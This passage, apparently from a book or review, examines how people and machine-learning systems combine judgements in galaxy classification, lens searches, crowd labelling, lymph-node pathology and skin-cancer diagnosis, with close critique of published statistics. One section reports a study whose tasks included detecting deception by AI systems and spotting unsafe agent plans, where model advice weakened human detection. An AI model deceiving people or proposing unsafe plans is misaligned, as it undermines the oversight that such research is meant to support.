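The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the rule favours asking the person, and c is the penalty for asking. The other penalty, ℓ, grows as the blended prediction gives less probability to the correct answer. Training adjusts both q and the model's predictions.

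When q is close to 1, the model's prediction hardly matters. Suppose the person is right, and the model raises its probability for the correct answer from 40% to 90%. If q is 0.9, the blended probability rises from 94% to 99%. If q is 0.1, it rises from 46% to 91%, and the usual logarithmic penalty falls about 13 times as much. Training therefore focuses on improving the model's predictions in cases that the person is unlikely to see.

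After training, the system queries a person when q is greater than (1 − q) times the model's confidence in its top answer. With q at 0.45, for example, it queries the person if the model's confidence is 70% but not if it is 90%. In this version the person's answer is final. A more elaborate version estimates the value of information, as CrowdSynth did, and can merge the person's answer with the image features.

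A model that is less accurate alone can make the team better if its extra mistakes fall on cases that the person handles. Imagine 100 galaxies, of which 60 are clear and 40 are faint, and a rule that sends the clear ones to a person and the faint ones to the machine:

| | Right on 60 clear galaxies | Right on 40 faint galaxies | Total alone | Total with the person on clear galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
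| Person | 57 | 24 | 81 | – |
| Model trained to work alone | 54 | 28 | 82 | 85 |
| Model trained for the team | 42 | 36 | 78 | 93 |

The team model gets 12 more clear galaxies wrong, but this doesn't affect the team's results because the person classifies those. It also gets 8 more faint galaxies right, all of which add to the team's correct answers. A model with unlimited capacity and data could learn both kinds of galaxy well, so it wouldn't need to give up accuracy on one to improve on the other.

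Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with training the model first and the rule second, using galaxies and a public set of lymph-node tissue slides, some of which contained breast cancer. They measured total loss, which is the error rate plus a penalty for asking people, so a lower figure could reflect fewer mistakes, fewer questions or both. On galaxies, joint training of the value-of-information version reduced this loss by an average of 39% for the simplest networks and about 9% for larger ones. On the slides, the average reduction was about 5% for the simplest networks and 2% or less for the others. This reduction grew in several comparisons when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm.

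The slides show the mechanism most clearly. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of this group, while the jointly trained one made no errors there. But the jointly trained model made more errors in another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, joint training lowered the loss by only 2%. Only 127 slides had pathologists' answers, and not all the differences between the two kinds of training were statistically significant.

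The galaxy result is more reliable because it used 4,000 test galaxies, but it compares the team with a weak human baseline, a single volunteer judged against the consensus of more than 30. Always asking the volunteer gave more than twice the loss of any other method. As with CrowdSynth, the team was predicting the crowd's verdict from a small part of the crowd.

Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), dealt with a theoretical difficulty in this kind of training. A computer can't easily minimise the number of team errors directly, so it minimises a smoother quantity instead, and the two may not have the same best solution. They treated "pass this to the expert" as one more class that the model could predict, and used this loss:

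loss = −log P(correct class) − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0] × log P(pass to expert)

The second term rewards passing a case to the expert only if the expert would get it right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the fewest possible team errors. The guarantee doesn't cover the small models for which Wilder and colleagues found the largest gains.

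### Merging labels and confidence

Fusion uses both the person's and the machine's judgement on every case, whereas routing discards one of them on most cases. Fusion can therefore use a person's weak suspicion to correct a machine prediction that is only slightly wrong. In the experiment with noisy photographs, Steyvers and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort each picture into one of 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined these answers with the scores from an image-recognition network. Including the confidence ratings made the combined answers more accurate.

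They found that fusion can beat both parties even when one is clearly better, provided the gap in accuracy stays within a limit. This limit is larger when the two parties' confidence is less correlated.

A simplified yes-or-no case shows why. Suppose each party's evidence is a number that is positive when it favours the right answer. The machine's evidence averages M and the person's averages P, where M is the larger. Both vary randomly from case to case with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two variations is ρ. Adding the two numbers gives an average of M + P and a standard deviation of √(2 + 2ρ). The sum is right more often than the machine when (M + P) ÷ √(2 + 2ρ) is greater than M, or equivalently when:

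P ÷ M > √(2 + 2ρ) − 1

For a machine that is right 85% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Accuracy the person needs for the sum to beat the machine | Accuracy of the sum if the person scores 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 81% | just under 85% |

Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.4 between a network and a person and 0.7 between two networks. At those values, adding a person who scores 80% would improve on this machine alone, but adding a second network with the same score would not. The sum gives the machine and its partner equal weight, which is too little for the more accurate machine. With the best possible weights, the condition loosens to P ÷ M > ρ, and at a correlation of 0.4 the person would need to score only 66%. Choosing those weights requires cases with known answers.

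Astronomers have tested combining human and machine predictions in searches for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant ones into arcs or multiple images. Lenses are hard to find because fewer than one galaxy in a thousand is a detectable lens, and spiral arms can look like arcs. *A Bayesian approach to strong lens finding* (Holloway, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) converted scores from five neural networks and from volunteers on Space Warps, an online lens-hunting project, into calibrated probabilities, then combined them using Bayes' rule.

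At a threshold that wrongly flagged one non-lens in 1,000, the combination found 46% of the lenses and the best single classifier found 34%. This gain in accuracy is an example of complementarity. The volunteers' rankings of the images were nearly unrelated to the networks' rankings. The networks sometimes mistook spiral arms for arcs, and they rejected clusters of galaxies, which their training images had not included. The volunteers also had more information, because they could see versions of the images with the foreground galaxy's light removed.

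The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The data included only 189 lenses, about a quarter of them in the test set, so the difference between 34% and 46% amounts to about six lenses. The reference standard was experts' grades, and the study counted every ungraded object as a non-lens. A later search of another survey, *Discovering Strong Gravitational Lenses in the Dark Energy Survey* (2025), merged volunteers' votes with a single newer network. The combination did at least as well as the better of the two at each false-alarm rate, a more modest result than the earlier study's.

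Volunteers can't vote on every image in a survey as large as Euclid's, so its lens search first used network scores to choose which images to send to people. Five networks scored 68 million objects, volunteers inspected about 300,000 and experts graded about 30,000 (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*). The images with the highest network scores went straight to the experts. The search produced 15,072 "sure" or "probable" lenses. According to Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, that is more high-confidence candidates than all previous catalogues combined.

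About 60% of the "sure" lenses reached the experts directly from the networks. The other 40% reached them only because volunteers had picked them out, though the networks had usually scored these lenses highly enough to send them to the volunteers. To find out what the networks missed, the researchers also showed volunteers 50,000 random images. The networks had already sent seven "sure" or "probable" lenses from this set directly to the experts, and the volunteers found only one more that the networks would not have sent them. The volunteers mainly helped by sorting the networks' doubtful cases, which left the experts with fewer to grade. The search still lost thousands of lenses at the last step before the experts, because there weren't enough experts to look at more images.

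### Language models as labellers

Language models can do many of the labelling tasks that researchers used to give to paid crowds. Early studies often compared a model with individual workers, although a careful project collects several labels for each item and merges them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They had 415 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label 3,177 pieces of text from scientific articles by role, such as background, method or finding, and merged the workers' labels using eight algorithms.

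The best crowd result was 81.5% accurate, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 83.6%. When the researchers added GPT-4's labels to the workers' labels before merging them, two of the eight merging algorithms beat both results, with 87.5% and 87.0%. The better of the two was about 4 points more accurate than GPT-4 alone, but this approach requires paying for the whole crowd. The gain also depended on the algorithm, so a new project would need items with known answers to find out which one worked.

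Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a much broader test with recent models. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception by AI systems and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They used the most common answer among three raters as the human committee's answer.

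Working separately, the committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only the model on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would therefore give 78.0% accuracy, the oracle ceiling. Pairing people with a model also left more room for improvement than pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini, whose errors overlapped more with Sonnet's. The researchers chose tasks on which models scored below 70% in a screening test, so the room for improvement is probably larger than on everyday labelling work.

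To beat Sonnet, a routing rule had to choose correctly on more than 55% of the items that only one party got right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing, and the rules mostly failed. Even when the researchers used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, which favours the rules, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better party. Some combinations improved accuracy, but usually by much less than the ceiling allowed.

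Part of the problem is that the models' confidence only roughly indicated which answers were wrong. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%. Xu and colleagues had found the same limitation in GPT-5-mini, and better calibration doesn't necessarily remove it.

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of giving raters advice from a language model. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

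These averages don't show that the items people got right also changed. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when raters saw its candidate answers. With Gemini's method, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong. Accuracy rose on the items that the models got right. Advice therefore led people to make more of the same errors as the models, leaving fewer human corrections for a later routing rule to use. The researchers caution that they compared the conditions observationally, so other differences between them may explain some of the change.

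Raters often seem to have reviewed the model's work instead of reaching their own answers. On a dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% on a dataset about human values. Advice also made the committees worse at spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. They recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans unaided, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions.

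The better result in He and colleagues' study may be due to fusion, since their algorithms could use how strongly many workers agreed on each item, whereas Shi and colleagues' routing rules were limited to either one committee answer or one model answer. The studies also used different tasks, models and crowds, so comparing them can't show whether fusion would have captured more of the 12.7%.

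## Lymph-node slides: one pathologist's scores, then six pathologists with a tool

Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, examine slides to decide whether breast cancer has spread to a lymph node. Fusion and advice have each produced a combination that beat both person and machine at this task. The two best-known studies used different slides and different pathologists, so comparing them can't show which method is better. But their reference standards were more reliable than a crowd's vote, because a laboratory can check a slide with an extra stain.

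When surgeons remove a breast tumour, they often also remove the sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that fluid from the tumour reaches. A laboratory slices the nodes thinly and dyes the slices pink and purple, and a pathologist searches them for tumour cells. A deposit more than 2 mm across, called a macrometastasis, is usually easy to see. A micrometastasis, between 0.2 and 2 mm, is easy to miss. Anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells, which usually don't affect treatment. In doubtful cases, the laboratory can add an antibody stain that marks a protein found in breast cancer cells but not normally in lymph nodes. The stain makes small deposits much easier to find, but it costs more and takes longer.

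### The Camelyon16 contest

Camelyon16 was an open contest for software that finds these metastases. The organisers gave teams 270 digitised slides from two Dutch hospitals, with the tumours outlined, and tested their programs on about 130 more. Wilder and colleagues later used slides from this contest to train a model and a routing rule together.

*Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes the entry from Harvard and MIT that won the first round. The program discarded the blank background, which made up 82% of the average image, and cut the tissue into small squares. A neural network trained on millions of such squares estimated the probability that each one contained tumour. Many of its early mistakes were on healthy tissue that resembled cancer, so the team retrained it with more examples of such tissue.

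Together, the estimates formed a heatmap of the slide. A random forest then converted 28 measurements of the heatmap, such as the length of the suspicious region, into a probability that the slide contained cancer.

The machine's AUC was 0.925, and a pathologist who examined the same test slides for the organisers scored 0.966. When Wang and colleagues merged the machine's predictions with the pathologist's, the AUC rose to 0.995, higher than either achieved alone.

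### What the "85 percent reduction" measures

Wang and colleagues described the result as a reduction of about 85% in the human error rate. They treated one minus the AUC as the error rate, which fell from 3.4% to 0.52%. But one minus the AUC is the share of pairs of one cancerous and one healthy slide that a reader ranks in the wrong order. The final test set had 49 cancerous slides and 80 healthy ones, which makes 3,920 pairs. The pathologist's score is equivalent to ranking about 132 of them wrongly, and the combination's to about 20.

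The pathologist's sensitivity and specificity imply only 4 mistakes on 129 slides: 3 missed cancers and 1 false alarm. An 85% reduction would leave less than one mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't choose a cut-off for the combined score, so they couldn't count its wrong diagnoses.

Some of the gain may have come from the pathologist's rating scale, which had only five levels, from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor". Many slides therefore received the same rating, and the AUC counts a tie between a cancerous slide and a healthy one as half right. If the pathologist had used just two ratings, the 3 missed cancers would have tied with the 79 slides correctly called healthy, and the AUC would have been 0.963, almost the same as the actual AUC. A machine could break these ties and bring the AUC close to 1 without changing any of the pathologist's diagnoses. Breaking the ties would still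 be useful, because a laboratory could recheck the most suspicious slides among those the pathologist had called healthy.

Wang and colleagues don't give the formula they used to combine the two sets of scores. A simple average would be a fair test. Fitted weights would make the result less convincing, because they mention human readings only for the test slides, so they would have fitted the weights to the same slides they used to measure the result.

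The sample was also small, with one pathologist and 130 test slides. The organisers' 95% confidence interval for the pathologist's AUC ran from 0.927 to 0.998, which includes the combination's score. Comparing the pathologist with the combination on the same slides could still have shown a reliable difference, but Wang and colleagues reported no such test. They attributed the gain to errors that were "not strongly correlated", without giving a coefficient or the number of slides that both the pathologist and the model got wrong. The pathologist made only about four mistakes, so any estimate of the overlap would have been very rough.

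By the time the contest closed in November 2016, a second entry from the Harvard and MIT team had improved on the first, with an AUC of 0.994 and no human help. Its main addition was a step that evened out staining differences between slides. Adding the pathologist's ratings to this model could hardly have raised the AUC further.

### How time pressure changes the human score

The pathologist in this comparison had no time limit and spent about 30 hours on the test slides, which would be impractical in any hospital. The organisers therefore also asked 11 pathologists to read the same slides in about two hours, a pace they considered realistic.

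| | One pathologist, no time limit | Average of 11 pathologists, about two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time per slide | 14 minutes | 1 minute |
| AUC | 0.966 | 0.810 |
| Sensitivity, all metastases | 93.8% | 62.8% |
| Sensitivity, micrometastases | 89% | 38% |
| Specificity | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The hurried pathologists rarely raised false alarms, but they missed most of the micrometastases, and even the best of them missed 37%. They still found 93% of the macrometastases, so the lack of time mattered most for small metastases.

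The first Harvard and MIT entry was therefore worse than the unhurried pathologist but better than all 11 hurried ones, the best of whom had an AUC of 0.884. A study that used only the hurried group as its baseline could easily have shown augmentation.

The two tests differed in more than time. The 11 pathologists used microscopes, while the unhurried one worked on a screen and marked every deposit. Dutch laboratories also have to apply the antibody stain to any node that looks healthy, so pathologists used to this safeguard may search the ordinary slide less thoroughly.

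### Six pathologists with outlines on the slide

Google researchers used the contest's slides to develop an algorithm that later became LYNA (Lymph Node Assistant). In *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images*, Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues (2017) report AUCs above 0.97 on the contest's test slides and on 110 others. They also found that two of the contest's training slides labelled normal contained cancer.

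Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, tested LYNA as a source of advice. Six American pathologists, none of them breast specialists, read 70 slides twice, once with LYNA's help and once without. The readings were at least four weeks apart, and half the group used LYNA in the first reading. Three other pathologists had set the reference standard using ordinary slides and the antibody stain.

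LYNA outlined predicted tumour directly on the image, in cyan where confidence was high and in green where it was moderate. Too many false alarms might have led pathologists to ignore the outlines, so the software showed green ones only when there were fewer than three cyan ones, and then showed at most three outlines in total. An earlier design put a heatmap beside the slide, but it didn't save as much time in a pilot study.

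With LYNA's help, sensitivity for micrometastases rose from 83.3% to 91.2%, and five of the six pathologists improved. The reported percentages and errors give these counts, leaving out eight slides with only isolated tumour cells:

| Correct readings | Without LYNA | With LYNA |
|---|---|---|
| Micrometastases (19 slides, 114 readings) | 95 | 104 |
| Macrometastases (19 slides, 114 readings) | 110 | 108 |
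| Healthy slides (24 slides, 144 readings) | 143 | 144 |
| All 372 readings | 348 (93.5%) | 356 (95.7%) |

The average time to read a slide with a micrometastasis fell from 117 to 61 seconds. On healthy slides it fell from 137 to 111 seconds, which matters more in practice because most nodes are healthy. Steiner and colleagues estimated an overall saving of about 20% on a typical mix of cases.

The assisted pathologists also did better than LYNA alone. LYNA's receiver operating characteristic curve shows its sensitivity and specificity at each cut-off. On the micrometastases and healthy slides, the area under this curve was 0.985. Each of the six assisted pathologists was above the curve, so no cut-off would have let LYNA match that pathologist on both measures. This result shows complementarity, and it is more useful than Wang and colleagues' because it concerns final diagnoses. The margin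 is uncertain, though, because one slide out of 19 changes LYNA's sensitivity by about 5 percentage points.

### How the pathologists used the outlines

LYNA outlined at least one region on every slide that contained a metastasis. It also outlined regions on 8 of the 24 healthy slides, so a pathologist who treated every outline as cancer would have had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 67%. All six pathologists dismissed every false alarm. Seven of those eight slides had only green outlines, mostly around immune cells or the dense areas where those cells multiply. The eighth had a cyan outline around dead fatty tissue. Pathologists know what these look like, so they could reject the outlines on sight.

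LYNA and the pathologists had complementary strengths on this task. A small tumour is hard to find on a large slide, but a pathologist can usually judge the cells directly once an outline shows where to look. LYNA did much of the searching, and the pathologists checked the areas it outlined. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study probably had a harder job, because judging a language model's answer could take as much work as answering the question themselves.

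The pathologists sometimes dismissed correct outlines too. On one slide, LYNA had marked a macrometastasis in green, but its cells looked unremarkable and the staining was poor. All six pathologists called the slide healthy with LYNA's help, compared with four without it. Another slide had more than 200 scattered tumour cells, just enough to count as a micrometastasis. LYNA highlighted some of them, but nobody gave the correct answer with or without help, though many of the pathologists noticed isolated tumour cells or said they would order the antibody stain. These two slides account for 12 of the pathologists' 16 mistakes with LYNA's help.

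Steiner and colleagues point out that they couldn't test what happens when the algorithm misses a cancer completely, because every slide with a metastasis had at least one outline. A pathologist who trusts the tool might search an unmarked slide less carefully. This is a practical concern because some of the time saved on healthy slides may come from less thorough searching.

The pathologists also lacked much of their usual information. They saw one ordinary slide at a time and could not order the antibody stain, look at other slices of the node or examine the original tumour. The slides included no lymphomas or infections, which a pathologist might notice but LYNA was not trained to find.

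Without the tool, the six pathologists found 83% of micrometastases, compared with 38% in the contest's timed test. Steiner and colleagues suggest this was partly because their pathologists spent longer on each slide, averaging about a minute and a half instead of one minute. The researchers expected the tool to help more in a busier setting.

### Newer tools and routine work

Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, tested a commercial tool from Visiopharm in routine work at a hospital in Utrecht. For eight months, the pathologists alternated every two weeks between working with and without the tool. Whenever they found no cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory applied the antibody stain, which revealed any cancer they had missed.

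On the ordinary slides, the pathologists found 7 of 14 micrometastases without the tool and 8 of 10 with it. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. The tool alone outlined 23 of the 24, including one that an assisted pathologist overlooked, probably because the tool had outlined it in the colours for low and medium suspicion.

To calculate the tool's 96% sensitivity, a researcher counted a metastasis as found if the tool had outlined it, however many false alarms there were. The figure therefore doesn't mean the tool would have diagnosed slides better than the assisted pathologists. The average slide had about ten outlines, most in the low-suspicion colour, and pathologists still had to decide which ones were cancer.

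The antibody stain would have caught the missed metastases anyway, so the tool mainly saved labour and money. Assisted pathologists were about a third less likely to need the stain to detect a metastasis, after adjusting for its size. In 27 timed cases, the average time spent on the ordinary slides fell from about six minutes to under four.

The same tool saved time but did not improve accuracy in a study at Ohio State University. In *AI for pathologists*, Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026) had five pathologists and a trainee read 172 slides covering 12 types of cancer, although the tool had been trained only on breast and colon cancer. The readers were right 93.3% of the time with or without it, while the average reading time fell from 55 to 42 seconds. With the antibody stain instead of the tool, accuracy was 97.3% and reading took 26 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the stain.

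A third tool, LYDIA, improved both speed and accuracy in a simulated workflow. In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA*, Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues (2026) had four pathologists read 105 slides from patients with breast, colon, lung or skin cancer, always first unaided and then with the tool. With the tool, their sensitivity rose from 77% to 87%, their specificity from 89% to 93%, and their average reading time fell from 90 to 61 seconds. Some of the improvement may have come from having seen the slides before. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that sells the tool.

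LYDIA alone may have been more accurate than the pathologists were with its help. The average of the pathologists' sensitivity and specificity was 90% when they used it. LYDIA's own average was between 92% and 94%, depending on the cancer, at a cut-off that gave 99% sensitivity. That test used the larger set of 351 slides from which the 105 came, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They suggest that the pathologists did better with LYDIA than without it, but no better than LYDIA alone, in contrast to Steiner and colleagues' result.

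False alarms remain a problem for tools of this kind. *Head-to-head comparison of two artificial intelligence tools for detecting lymph-node metastases* (2025) tested the Visiopharm tool and LYDIA on slides from 455 patients with six types of cancer. Both were very good at finding macrometastases, but their false alarms, particularly in lung cancer, could limit their practical use.

Machines can still find cancers that pathologists miss in ordinary practice. *Artificial intelligence-based pathological model for pan-cancer lymph node metastasis detection* (2026) includes a prospective test on 1,389 patients at nine Chinese hospitals. The model found metastases in 21 patients whose pathologists had missed them. It also missed some cancers, with sensitivity as low as 93% at one hospital.

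Time savings have varied widely. In *Region-Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole-Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer*, neither of two experts became significantly faster with AI, but they were already quick, with median times of 15 and 25 seconds. In *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, one pathologist's median time on slides without metastases fell from 88 seconds to 6, and another's from 49 to 11, though the study had only ten such slides. A pathologist who spends six seconds on a slide can't search much of it and must be relying heavily on the tool having marked nothing, the risk that Steiner and colleagues were unable to test.

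A randomised trial could measure how often this leads to missed cancers. Nanfang Hospital's trial *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis* will compare AI-assisted with ordinary slide reading for many diseases at several hospitals, but its registry entry lists it as not yet enrolling.

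## Skin cancer images: what form the machine's advice takes and who gains from it

LYNA's outlines helped pathologists search a large slide for something small. In a close-up of a suspicious mole, the lesion already fills the picture, and the doctor has to decide what it is. A machine can advise the doctor in several ways, such as giving a probability for each possible diagnosis or showing similar past images. In the main experiment on skin lesions, some of these forms of advice did not help.

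### Four kinds of advice

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 raters from 41 countries through an online platform, including 169 qualified dermatologists, 77 dermatology trainees and 38 general practitioners. The raters looked at dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying device that shows structures below the skin's surface. Each image showed a pigmented lesion with one of seven diagnoses. Three counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group made up of actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and very early carcinomas. The other four, including ordinary moles, were benign. The reference diagnosis came from a biopsy for about half the images, and from long-term follow-up or expert agreement for most of the rest.

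Raters worked through batches of 28 images, four for each of seven diagnoses. They diagnosed each image unaided, then saw one of four kinds of advice and answered again. Three of the four kinds of advice came from the same neural network.

| Advice | Average time to answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
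| The machine's probability that the lesion is malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar past images with known diagnoses, chosen by the machine | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| The share of 511 earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

The malignancy probability didn't help, probably because only the exact diagnosis counted as correct. A rater who learns that a lesion is 84% likely to be malignant still doesn't know whether it is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the probability could still help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Raters did respond to it. On average, they switched between benign and malignant diagnoses at a probability below 25% rather than at 50%, as one would expect if they considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm.

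The similar images required more work because raters had to compare the new lesion with the four closest matches for each diagnosis and judge which group it resembled most. This took about three times as long as answering unaided, and raters enlarged fewer of the images over time. Another way of choosing or displaying the images might work better.

Explaining a prediction seems to matter less than choosing the right kind of prediction, which is consistent with the small average effect of explanations and confidence displays in other fields. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Adding explanations in terms that dermatologists use raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by 2.8 percentage points, compared with the same kind of advice without explanations.

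### Matching the machine, and beating it

The 13-point gain is large, but it is only augmentation, meaning an improvement over the raters working alone. Tschandl and colleagues also measured the machine alone, which was right on 80.3% of the test images. More than half of those images were moles, whereas the raters saw equal numbers of each diagnosis. It is therefore fairer to compare the assisted raters' 77.0% with the machine's average accuracy across the seven diagnoses, which was almost the same at 77.7%. Tschandl and colleagues write in their summary that good advice improves on both the machine and the physicians, but their results for individual raters don't support this.

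The paper's results for groups show complementarity, since people and the machine together were more accurate than either alone. Using 600 images with at least three ratings each, the researchers repeatedly drew three to five ratings at random and took the most common answer as the group's diagnosis. They then tried fusion, which averages the share of the group that chose each diagnosis with the machine's probability for it. Single raters were right 64.8% of the time, groups 73.7%, the machine 76.9%, and groups merged with the machine 81.0%.

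The average lets people overrule the machine when its prediction is uncertain. Suppose four of five raters say "melanoma" and one says "mole", while the machine gives 45% to melanoma, 50% to mole and 5% to other diagnoses. The average is 62.5% for melanoma and 35% for mole, so the combined diagnosis is melanoma. If the machine instead gives 5% to melanoma and 95% to mole, the average is 42.5% for melanoma and 57.5% for mole, so the combined diagnosis is mole.

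The comparison between advice and fusion isn't quite fair, because the advice went to one person and the fusion used several. Tschandl and colleagues don't report the result of merging a single rater's answer with the machine's, so some of fusion's advantage may come from having more people. Groups are also much harder to arrange than software, since a clinic that can run a program on every mole can rarely ask five doctors to look at each one.

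### Experience and confidence

Less experienced raters gained more from the seven probabilities, although the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18). Raters with less than a year's experience changed their first diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 15% for those with more than ten years.

The researchers inferred confidence from speed, counting an answer as confident if it was faster than the rater's own average. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident (a change of −0.7 points, well within chance). When the machine disagreed with them, they changed their answer 54% of the time if unsure and 30% if confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the machine. That recommendation is based on only 15 experts, and the least experienced raters couldn't safely follow it, since they tended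 to accept advice that contradicted their answer even when they were confident.

Raters also used the probabilities. They switched more often when the machine gave its own answer a much higher probability than theirs, and when they kept a different answer, it was usually one the machine had ranked second or third. This is sensible if the probabilities are well calibrated, but it can mislead raters when the machine gives a wrong answer a high probability.

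The gain also varied by disease and was largest, at 31.5 points, for actinic keratoses and early carcinomas. To find out why the machine did well on these, the researchers mapped the parts of each image that most affected its predictions, and found that the skin around the lesion mattered more than it did for other diagnoses. Actinic keratoses grow on sun-damaged skin, a clue that people often miss because they concentrate on the lesion. After a lecturer told 189 medical students to look for this damage, their accuracy on actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3% without the machine's help. The students had seen the same images a few minutes earlier, which may explain a little of the rise.

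### When the advice is wrong

In a second experiment, Tschandl and colleagues gave 155 raters false advice on some images. Whenever the machine's top diagnosis was correct, the researchers rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median rater gained 9.5 percentage points with the machine's real output but lost 6.3 points with the false output, compared with working unaided.

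Every experience group did worse with the false advice, including the 14 raters with more than ten years' experience. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's error that one would have avoided when working alone. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the same problem in mammography, where wrong suggestions cut very experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46% in one experiment. A hospital therefore can't rely solely on an expert's final decision to catch a faulty machine's errors. Experts are most likely to follow the machine when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to tell that it is wrong.

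Doctors may find a random wrong diagnosis easier to reject than a real machine's mistakes. If a machine confuses a melanoma with a mole that looks very like one, its answer will seem plausible to the doctor. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that trainee doctors in a randomised trial with patients at a Korean hospital also did worse when a real system gave them incorrect advice.

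Such faults are likely when a machine receives images unlike its training images. Tschandl and colleagues' network gave the exact diagnosis for 76% of the standard test images but only 54% of photographs patients took of themselves. Newer models may cope better. Anriot and colleagues compared doctors with machines on a broad mix of everyday cases, and McNulty (2026) reports that an early neural network was right 56.7% of the time and a newer model, PanDerm, 72.2%. Doctors with more than ten years' dermoscopy experience scored 74.2%.

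### Light and dark skin

Advice can also help some patients more than others. Groh, Badri and colleagues tested this in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. The 364 images mostly showed inflammatory conditions, such as eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, and one cancer that can resemble them, cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. Doctors entered up to three possible diagnoses. If the machine's suggestion wasn't among them, they could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

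On the eight main diseases, the machine's suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% and that of primary-care doctors from 13% to 22%. These figures are low because the doctors had only one photograph, no patient to question and no list of answers to choose from. Both groups gained 9 percentage points, so the gap between them stayed at 14. Some doctors instead received suggestions from an improved version, which the researchers created by correcting 65% of the real machine's mistakes. With help from this version, primary-care doctors were 4 percentage points more accurate than unaided dermatologists.

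Before seeing any advice, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 5 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and primary-care doctors' were 3 points less accurate. On the eight main diseases, the machine was about equally accurate on dark skin (58%) and light skin (56%). Its suggestions still widened the accuracy gap among primary-care doctors by 5 points, but did not significantly change the gap among dermatologists.

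A machine equally accurate for everyone can therefore still make care less equal, because the doctor has to recognise when it is right. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors may not know which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin. The Lyme rash, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A doctor who has seen only the red version might reject a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. Without the machine's help, primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were also 7 percentage points less likely to list the right diagnosis for dark skin than for light skin.

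Wrong suggestions did little harm in this experiment. They lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 1.2 points in both groups, which could be chance, and doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion less than 2% of the time. But these doctors were right only 13% or 27% of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses to abandon, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks next to Tschandl and colleagues'. Some wrong suggestions were also easy to dismiss, because when the machine predicted "other", meaning none of the eight main diseases, the website suggested one of the remaining diseases at random.

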